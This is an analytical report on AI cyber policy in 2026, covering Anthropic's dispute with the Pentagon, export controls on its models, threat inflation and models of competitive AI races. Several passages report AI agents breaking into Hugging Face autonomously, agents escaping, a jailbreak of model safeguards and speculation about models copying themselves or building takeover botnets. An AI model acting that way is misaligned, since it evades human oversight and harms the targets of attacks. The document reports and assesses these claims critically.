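The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the feared loss would therefore have come from other customers, such as contractors afraid of losing their own government work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, however, Amodei (2026) told customers on 5 March that the formal designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. Both statements could be true, because the letter Anthropic had received was much narrower than Hegseth's post.

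The losses Lin could describe were smaller. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the label, and one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, after only a month, so their effect over a year is unknown. By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), though this figure deserves some caution because it is a plaintiff's estimate of its own losses.

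Refusing also had a benefit, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the break. The surge shows that a refusal can please some customers while angering another. But downloads are free, and a chart position doesn't show how many people paid or were still using the app a month later, so it is little evidence of whether the refusal brought in as much money as it lost.

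On Lin's reading, the publicity that presumably attracted those users also led to the punishment. Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years, and nobody had complained that they made it a security risk. Hegseth first raised the label after the argument had reached the newspapers. A developer that wants to avoid Anthropic's experience might argue about its limits only in private, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell when a company drops one.

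Anthropic had judged both limits essential, so giving them up to keep a contract would have been a safety shortcut as defined earlier. It refused and still led Epoch AI's capability index in November. This is only modest evidence that a developer can show restraint without falling behind, because Anthropic gave up a customer but did not have to delay a model while its rivals released theirs. OpenAI, a rival, told the government that it opposed the label, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

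### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August Lin struck down one of them, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, which said of their contract talks, "I think we are very close here". Officials were also discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin did not think they would have done either if they had feared sabotage. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic welcomed the decision. But the other designation was still in force, so the ruling did not end the exclusion. In Washington Examiner's *Pentagon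 confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Michael says that Anthropic is still a designated risk.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused certain uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas cited "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In April the court had declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

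Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while Lin's ruling protects the company's other government sales and its business with contractors on non-military work.

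The appeals court's decision matters to other developers too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling broadens the conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk. CCIA is a trade association that had backed Anthropic in the case, but its concern seems justified. Before 2026, the worst a developer could expect for disagreeing with the Pentagon about safety terms was to lose the contract. Now it also risks an official finding that it endangers national security.

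### The order to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, not the US government, limited who could use Mythos Preview in April. The company briefed officials before the launch and later gave government partners access. Lin's order cites press reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyers defended the supply chain label in court on 19 May while the administration was working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats.

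Mythos also helped move the administration away from its preference for light regulation, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). On 2 June the administration issued an executive order that set up a clearinghouse for AI and cyber security. Through this body, the government can take up to 30 days to screen certain frontier models before their developers release them. A 30-day delay is long in an industry where OpenAI followed Project Glasswing with GPT-5.4-Cyber in a week. If the government screened all American labs equally, none would fall behind the others, but all would lose some of their lead over Chinese developers.

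Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed a much harsher limit. In a letter sent three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he ordered Anthropic to block both models for all foreign nationals. The government did not publish the letter (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*), but Reuters obtained a copy and a US official confirmed it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Lutnick feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone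 to ensure compliance.

Anthropic later said the government had issued the order because it had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's summary in *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's timeline gives 30 June as the date the Commerce Department ended the order. Fable 5 then returned gradually, and the government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations.

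Banning foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal who knew the method could still have used it, and a foreign spy could have used a stolen American account. The Stimson Center suggests that, so soon after the Pentagon dispute, such controls might also serve to discipline companies the administration dislikes. There is little evidence of that here, since the order followed a specific technical report and lasted 18 days, and officials had been seeking Anthropic's help with Mythos for two months. But the government could have answered the suspicion more easily if it had published the letter and its reasons.

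Anthropic lost 18 days of sales under the order because of one weakness in its safeguards, and OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber during that time. The order gave every developer a strong reason to make its safeguards robust, but also a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses it finds in its own models and to look for them in its rivals'. Amazon's motives are unclear, since it builds competing models but is also a major investor in Anthropic.

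### How Washington reads Chinese progress

While the two American models were unavailable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools). Opus 4.8 was weaker than Fable 5, so China had not caught up with Mythos. But anyone could download GLM-5.2, while Washington was still debating how to restore access for Anthropic's customers.

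American officials mostly argue about how fast China is catching up. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead. AISI's July estimate for cyber skills was slightly shorter, at four to seven months. Also in June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

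People outside government disagreed more sharply. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might be keeping much better models private. Nobody can rule this out, but China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so it would struggle to train many such models. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, argued that China lacks the chips and data to compete at the frontier.

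Kimi K3.1 Pro has since made that view harder to hold, at least for hacking, because it roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests. The intelligence services that worried Lutnick in June could download a comparable model five months later. Had the June order stayed in force, it would have given American defenders about five months, during which their allies would also have had no access to Mythos 5.

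Cutting off foreigners also has a commercial cost. The Stimson Center argues that the order showed other countries that Washington could withhold American AI at will, and that some may choose Chinese models instead. No government can switch off a downloaded copy of a model. A shift to Chinese models would work against Sacks's goal of a world that runs on American technology. The June order also helps the Chinese experts in Global Times who object to Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI, because it named China as a reason to cut off the rest of the world.

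Chinese models are also spreading inside the United States. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report which found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

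The worry, like the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, is that a supplier might have built something harmful into a model. It is more plausible with Chinese companies because they answer to a rival government. However, a company that runs downloaded weights on its own computers does not have to send any data to China, and the developer cannot alter or disable the company's copy. The model could still have a hidden flaw trained into it, which testing might not find. The chairs also recommend building up American open models as a replacement, though Chinese intelligence services could download those too.

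## Public fear of AI cyberattacks

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. A fear appeal is a message meant to change behaviour or policy by frightening its audience. A fear appeal can be accurate, like the picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, and a threat can be inflated without frightening anyone, for example through overestimates in a spreadsheet.

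Companies that sell AI, critics who want it regulated and former security officials have all issued frightening warnings about AI cyberattacks. Altman's charge of fear-based marketing was about what one company stood to gain. Whether such warnings mislead the public depends instead on how they compare with actual attacks.

### Lawson's five tactics

Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, studies how Americans talk about cyber security. Lawson's term "cyber-doom" covers stories in which hackers bring a whole society to a halt, usually by cutting off its power, money or communications. *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (Lawson, 2026) applies that research to AI and describes five tactics:

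- **Conflation:** lumping quite different threats together. The combined danger looks bigger, but it becomes harder to say what would reduce it.
- **Strategic ambiguity:** being vague enough that readers supply the alarming conclusion themselves. A writer can be vague about the harm ("mayhem") or about the cause of a harm that really occurred.
- **Appropriation:** using the fear that an unrelated event has caused to warn about a future AI attack.
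- **Turning fact into fiction:** going a step further and blaming AI for the event without evidence.
- **Determinism:** describing future attacks as certain.

Lawson's main example is an attack on French supermarkets. Early on 12 October 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration systems at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets and reportedly forced the equipment into a continuous defrost cycle. ABC News' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing as stores scramble to restock* (2026) reports that temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, and that the Intermarché chain lost "tens of millions of euros" in a day.

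The weakness was ordinary. The same day, the French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, published *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), an alert about two series of refrigeration controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. CERT-FR noted that putting a device's management interface on the internet goes against good practice. Danfoss said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received security updates (Charlton and Durbin, *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems*, 2026).

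Ten days later Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, published a post about AI agents accessing American bank accounts. It also mentioned cyberattacks in Japan, a Latin American "Cybercartel", deepfakes and the attacks on French refrigerators. Marcus wrote that the French attacks "may have been facilitated by agents" and linked to a Wikipedia article that did not mention AI agents. Experts had already told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices needlessly exposed to the internet.

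Lawson finds all five tactics in the episode. The list treats separate problems as one, and the phrase "may have been" encourages readers to blame AI for a real event whose cause was unknown. The post uses alarm over spoiled food to warn about AI, and it comes close to inventing a role for AI in the attack. It also treats worse attacks as inevitable.

Lawson makes a similar complaint about the Associated Press, which wrote that it was unclear whether the attack involved AI. The agency then quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who said people should "absolutely expect" more such attacks because of AI. He also said an AI lab's experiment might have caused this one, since OpenAI had breached an Australian health department website in September.

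On 9 November, French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the fridge attacks and called them the first large-scale cyber sabotage on French territory, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack* (Poireault, 2026) reports that investigators found internet addresses linked to Iran, Farsi words in the traces the hackers left, and methods that matched earlier campaigns by the same Iranian unit. None of this evidence points to AI agents. If France is right, a lab experiment did not cause the food to spoil, though the hackers could still have used a model to find exposed controllers or write code.

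Lawson was therefore right to doubt the AI connection. The tactics are a less reliable sign that a warning is false, because an honest writer who does not know the cause of an attack also has to write "may". The difference is whether the writer has a reason to raise the possibility. Chandrasekaran had a recent precedent, while Marcus's link did not support his claim. A confident prediction can also be right, and the forecast that AI would bring more attacks has held up fairly well so far. Marcus's list also included attacks in Japan in which the government did suspect AI.

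Marcus was arguing for regulation that goes beyond frontier models, so companies with models to sell are not the only ones who exaggerate about AI attacks.

### "Day after" exercises, from RAND to the AI companies

People imagined digital catastrophes long before AI could hack anything. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces one form of the story to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. The film reached 100 million Americans. President Ronald Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in a diary that it helped to change his views on nuclear war.

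RAND, a think tank that had helped to invent modern wargaming, borrowed the film's title for a planning method in the early 1990s. Players worked through an imagined crisis and then returned to the present to decide what could have prevented it. In a 1996 exercise called "The Day After… in Cyberspace II", Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. RAND ran the exercise to advise DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on which security research to fund.

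Lawson lists many successors, among them Eligible Receiver, Cyber ShockWave and *American Blackout*. Some were more fictional than others. In Eligible Receiver, in 1997, a National Security Agency team exposed weak defences by breaking into real Pentagon networks, although it only simulated the attacks on the power grid. Cyber ShockWave, in 2010, was a televised tabletop exercise for former officials, so it could show only how they might talk in a crisis.

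On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies were running "day after" exercises of their own. According to Lawson's summary, the companies were preparing for a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that would cut off financial services, the internet, or power and water. Their preparations included "racing to educate members of Congress".

Lawson accepts that companies should plan for disasters, but complains that such exercises also work as marketing aimed at legislators and that journalists treat them as evidence of the threat. That criticism is sound, because rehearsing a power cut can show a company how ready it is but not how likely a power cut is. AISI's tests are much better evidence, since a model could have failed them, and until recently every model did fail the hardest one. The companies' forecast does at least have a date, and it will have been wrong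 if no such attack has occurred by October 2027.

Lawson's historical argument has a weak point. The article, published on 14 October, mocks the old RAND scenario by observing that cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses in the war that began in February. Two days before publication, Iranian hackers had spoiled food across France, if the French attribution is correct. The damage was nothing like that in RAND's scenario, but the idea of Iranian hackers attacking civilian targets was not absurd.

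Other warnings in 2026 drew on the 25th anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks. In late August, the House Intelligence Committee published a review that quoted Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, comparing AI with the "failure of imagination" that the official inquiry had found behind those attacks. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, used the same phrase in the New York Times. Philip Bobbitt, a former White House official, predicted an AI-designed cyberattack on critical infrastructure and an attack with an AI-designed disease.

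*The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) argues that American officials imagined too many exotic threats before the September 11 attacks, including cyber terrorism and biological weapons. The security writer Winn Schwartau had been warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried and failed to use anthrax, but the hijackers used knives and passenger planes.

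It is harder to show that these fears caused anyone to overlook the hijackers, since a government can worry about hackers and hijackers at once. Buchanan also argued, more narrowly, that private companies hold the best information about AI, and Lawson's history is not evidence against this. But attention and money are limited, and the French supermarkets needed someone to take old controllers off the internet more than they needed protection from an unprecedented AI attack.

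### What frightening messages do to people

Psychologists have tested fear appeals mainly on health topics such as smoking and vaccination. The usual theory is that people who receive a frightening message judge how serious the threat is to them and whether they can do anything about it. People who think the threat is serious tend to act if a remedy seems workable. If nothing seems likely to help, they try to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

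The largest review of fear appeals, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues called *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would score higher than one from a comparison group about 58% of the time. Messages that also told people what to do worked better. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired.

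*The Cyber-Doom Effect*, a 2016 paper by Lawson and three co-authors, examined tweets about *American Blackout*, a 2013 National Geographic film in which a cyberattack cuts off electricity across the United States for ten days. The paper concluded that such stories can leave people feeling fatalistic instead of prompting them to act. The tweets show how some viewers reacted in their own words, which a questionnaire might miss. But people who tweet during a television programme are not typical of its audience, and the study had no comparison group that had watched something milder, so viewers may already have been fatalistic about power cuts.

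Miguel Gomez and Christopher Whyte addressed that problem with experiments that randomly assigned people to different messages. Their 2021 article, *Breaking the Myth of Cyber Doom*, challenges the assumption that catastrophic language makes the public treat hacking as an emergency. They argue that years of ordinary incidents have made people used to digital insecurity, so such language affects them less than either its users or its critics expect.

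It is unclear how far any of this applies to a frightened employee or computer user. Karen Renaud and Marc Dupuis reviewed the research in *Cyber Security Fear Appeals: Unexpectedly Complicated* (2019) and found disagreement even about whether fear appeals help. Studies in cyber security varied so much in design that Renaud and Dupuis could not derive firm advice from them, and they proposed a standard procedure for future experiments.

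The findings conflict less than they seem to, because most health messages come with a remedy, while viewers of *American Blackout* had no way to repair the power grid. The French alert about refrigerators was useful because it told shops to disconnect the controllers or restrict access to them, reset any that hackers might have reached, install the available fixes and change the passwords. A warning that AI may soon bring down the internet gives ordinary readers nothing comparable to do.

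Such a warning may be meant for legislators rather than ordinary readers. Legislators can act on it by voting for funding or rules, but hardly any of this research tests whether fear changes their votes. The evidence that frightened citizens become fatalistic is therefore little help in predicting whether the AI companies' exercises will persuade Congress to act.

### The attack record in late 2026

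AI-assisted attacks are increasing. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a count of reports cannot show how many, and a single attack on a shared supplier could produce many reports at once.

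Newsweek reported that on 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Such warnings usually cover failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a warning that a water company was targeted does not necessarily mean that its water was cut off.

The NCSC drew the clearest distinction between the increase in attacks and fears of catastrophe. In November it reported the "marked rise" since September but said that the attacks were not novel. According to the agency, AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The agency has an obvious interest in promoting good practice, but the French attack fits its description.

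VulnCheck found that the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. (Just Security's older figure of 5 to 6% presumably counts exploitation differently.) But by mid-November, the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. If the share holds, attackers will exploit about 1,400 of those, compared with fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025. The steady share rules out the idea that AI lets attackers use every flaw it finds, but the people who patch software still have roughly twice as much work.

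Security professionals have objected most strongly to claims about AI acting on its own. The July break-in at Hugging Face and escapes by other companies' agents prompted many such claims. According to Lawfare, people who worry that AI could end humanity felt vindicated by the break-in, while Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it was "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!"

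Johnson (2026) collects the sceptics' arguments in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the incidents seriously but objected to the reasoning that AI can hack everything, therefore controls everything, and therefore kills everyone. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model after its release because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist, replied that the largest models run only on what are effectively supercomputers, so there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's best model running in the wild.

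Tait's point is a good answer to Coxon, since a hijacked home computer could not run such a model. But it does not address the more ordinary danger that someone with rented servers could download an open-weight model and use it to attack a hospital. An agent could also do a lot of damage while its model stayed in the developer's data centre, as happened to Hugging Face.

Amodei made a bolder prediction in an essay that called for slowing frontier AI. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, answered that this was "not a credible warning". The essay did not explain how the agents would break into so many machines or how the botnet would survive and escape the police.

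Amodei may have seen test results that outsiders have not, but accepting a warning based on private evidence requires a great deal of trust, especially when the company issuing it sells the technology. On the public evidence, this prediction is threat inflation, unlike the August open letter's more modest warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months.

The sceptics' weakness is that they reason mostly from past attacks, while the models are improving quickly, as AISI's results from April to December showed. Criminals will probably have models as good as December's best once open-weight developers catch up, and nobody can tell from the attacks recorded in autumn 2026 what they will do with them. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, takes a more cautious position that avoids this weakness. He says companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions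 and detect odd behaviour if they give up some capability and speed, and that nobody should accept harmful behaviour as inevitable.

### What polls say about AI risk and about China

In September 2026 a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans think AI has the potential to "destroy humanity". Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, blames AI executives who talk about their own product in apocalyptic terms, and notes that Amodei issued such a warning days before the poll.

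The poll cannot support that explanation. Hammer compares it with a December 2025 survey in which Americans were split on data centres. The two polls asked different questions, so they do not show that fear of extinction has risen. "Has the potential to" is also weak wording, because someone who puts the chance at 1% could agree, as could someone who expects the end within a decade. A question about humanity's destruction also does not measure fear of cyberattacks, which most people could worry about without expecting to die.

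Surveys that make people choose between speed and safety are more informative. Gallup put such a choice to about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, in a survey sponsored by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the National Security Commission on AI. Of the respondents, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Yet 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

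The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, found a similar preference two years earlier. In its July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. A sponsor can influence a result by choosing the wording, so it is reassuring that groups with nearly opposite views of the race got similar answers.

These questions still make caution seem to have few drawbacks. They do not specify how much slower "more slowly" is, and neither choice mentions that China might take the lead as a result. Respondents who want both strict rules and the best AI in the world did not have to choose between them.

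### Whether the race narrative persuades the public

An experiment from 2018 came closer to forcing that decision. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, published it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a report on a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned respondents to read a nationalist message about American leadership in AI, a message that an arms race could raise the risk of war, or an appeal to the common interests of humanity. A control group read no message.

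Everyone then rated two policies. The first was for the United States to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made an arms race worse. The second was for the United States to work hard at cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

On average people agreed weakly with both, and many apparently saw no contradiction between them. Among those who had read about the risk of war, support for cooperation was significantly higher than support for military investment. Talk of an arms race can therefore push the public towards restraint if it emphasizes that races can end in war. This is a problem for anyone who describes a race to win support for faster development, because people who hear "arms race" think of the danger as well as the rival.

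The experiment is dated because in 2018 no model could write a working exploit, ChatGPT did not exist, and few respondents had probably thought much about Chinese AI. Respondents also read only one short message, whereas politicians repeat the race narrative for years. Their weak agreement with two opposed policies suggests that their opinions were not firm, and a real crisis with China could change them.

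The narrative has had more visible success with officials. It appeared in the Senate hearings Leach studied and in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan promised fewer federal rules and came out within months of the Gallup survey in which only 9% of respondents preferred faster AI development with fewer rules. The narrative may not have changed officials' minds, since many may have already wanted less regulation and found China a convenient reason for it.

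Candidates have had to pay more attention to voters. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Hammer complained that politicians had made AI itself their bogeyman. If voters had feared losing to China more than they feared AI, more of those politicians would presumably have campaigned on building AI faster.

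## Why competition could make developers cut safety work

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use the exchange to introduce the puzzle of why rivals who all prefer to go slower would keep going fast.

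The usual answer rests on four premises:

1. **Being first pays.** The developer with the best model wins customers, prestige or military advantage that its rivals then do not get.
2. **Safety work costs time.** Testing and safeguards take people, computing power and weeks that could have gone into making the model more capable.
3. **Each developer bears only part of the harm.** If its model causes damage, most of the cost falls on others.
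4. **No developer can bind the others.** It cannot make its rivals match its own caution.

If all four conditions hold, a developer that spends an extra month on testing bears all the losses from the delay but receives only part of the benefit, while its rivals use the month to catch up. Each developer then does less safety work than they would all choose if they decided together.

Competition can lead a developer to take a safety shortcut, such as dropping a promised test. It can also reduce safety work even when nobody drops anything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI systems can themselves help with safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use and learn from each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

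All the models below assume the first and fourth premises. They differ mainly in how they treat the other two.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, in four steps:

1. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ.
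2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. "Enmity" measures how much the losing teams mind a rival's success. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

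Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, 1.5 and 1.2, and enmity is 1. The weaker team has nothing to lose by taking risks, so it would drop all its precautions to win, which would bring its score to 1.2. To stay ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety level to 0.3, since 1.5 − 0.3 is also 1.2. It wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were only 0.5, the weaker team would stop cutting precautions sooner, and the leader could keep a safety level of 0.6. With a capability gap of 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe at either level of enmity.

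If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and µ is 2, each team has a 50% chance of winning. By cutting its safety level from 1 to 0.9, a team would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. It would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of 5 points. The gain and loss cancel out, so both teams stay completely safe.

More knowledge therefore makes this race more dangerous. With µ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

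| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and two teams that know they are close push each other to cut safety. However, when enmity between teams is low and skimping on safety helps a lot in the race, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

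The model relies most on the second premise, that safety work slows a developer down. Because this premise is built into the score, the model can't show that it is true, only how far teams would cut safety work if it were. The third premise matters less, because in the model the winner loses everything in a disaster.

The finding about knowledge also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with one under which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. States that learn about each other may find that they are close and cut safety, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. The second effect is stronger unless small leads are very likely to decide the race, so public knowledge is usually safer than private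 knowledge.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, shows how not knowing a rival's progress can drive a race. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the government favoured speed partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

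At present, a small lead gives an AI developer little lasting advantage, because customers can switch when a better model appears, usually within months. The result of Emery-Xu and colleagues is therefore the better guide, unless AI begins to speed up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes permanent.

### How fast the labs would go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs advance AI rather than what precautions they take. Three labs each decide what share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

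During that period there is a risk of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The risk grows with the models' capability and with the size of each new step. It falls as safety researchers learn more, which they do at a steady rate however fast the models improve. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

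The labs have two reasons to hurry. First, they are competing for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Second, a catastrophe would destroy all three labs, but each counts only its own loss, which is in effect a third of the danger it adds. These reasons are the first and third premises. The second premise enters only through time, because no lab can cut its safety budget.

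Gan compares labs that choose for themselves with labs under a common rule, which sets one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff:

| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
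| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The research shares look extreme because cutting research delays arrival surprisingly little. With a research share of x per cent, a lab's arrival time in months is:

T = 12 × log₂[1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)]

The square root represents diminishing returns to research, so half the computing power still gives 71% of the speed. The powers of two come from assuming that a lab's research capacity doubles every year, so a lab that starts slowly works with far more chips later.

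Suppose a lab halves its research share from 50% to 25%:

- 2^(18/12) is 2.83, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.83.
- √(50/25) is 1.41, and 1.41 × 1.83 is 2.59.
- Adding 1 gives 3.59, and the base-2 logarithm of 3.59 is 1.84.
- 12 × 1.84 is 22.1 months, about four months later than before.

To arrive after 69 months, a lab has to cut its research share about 800-fold.

The same halving shows why no lab slows down alone. If one lab halves its research and the other two do not react, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 27%. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 72%, because the other two labs still create most of the danger. By Gan's payoff formula, the cautious lab ends up about 1% worse off. If all three halved their research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 66% and each lab would be about 35% better off. The loss from slowing down alone is small enough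 that a modest reward for caution might change a lab's decision, at least for a cut of this size.

Most of these numbers follow from assumptions made for a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set the importance of the prize at a level that produces that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain racing that fast in a situation that dangerous, but it cannot show that competition explains how fast real labs go.

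If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The gain is much smaller, and competition accounts for less of it. The model no longer fits if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because labs would then spend more than half their computing power on research even if speed did not affect the prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%, though the questions were not specifically about a takeoff at full speed.

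The common rule also looks better than it should because the labs' joint payoff leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner. A government that counted the benefits of new medicines, for example, would probably not wait 69 months.

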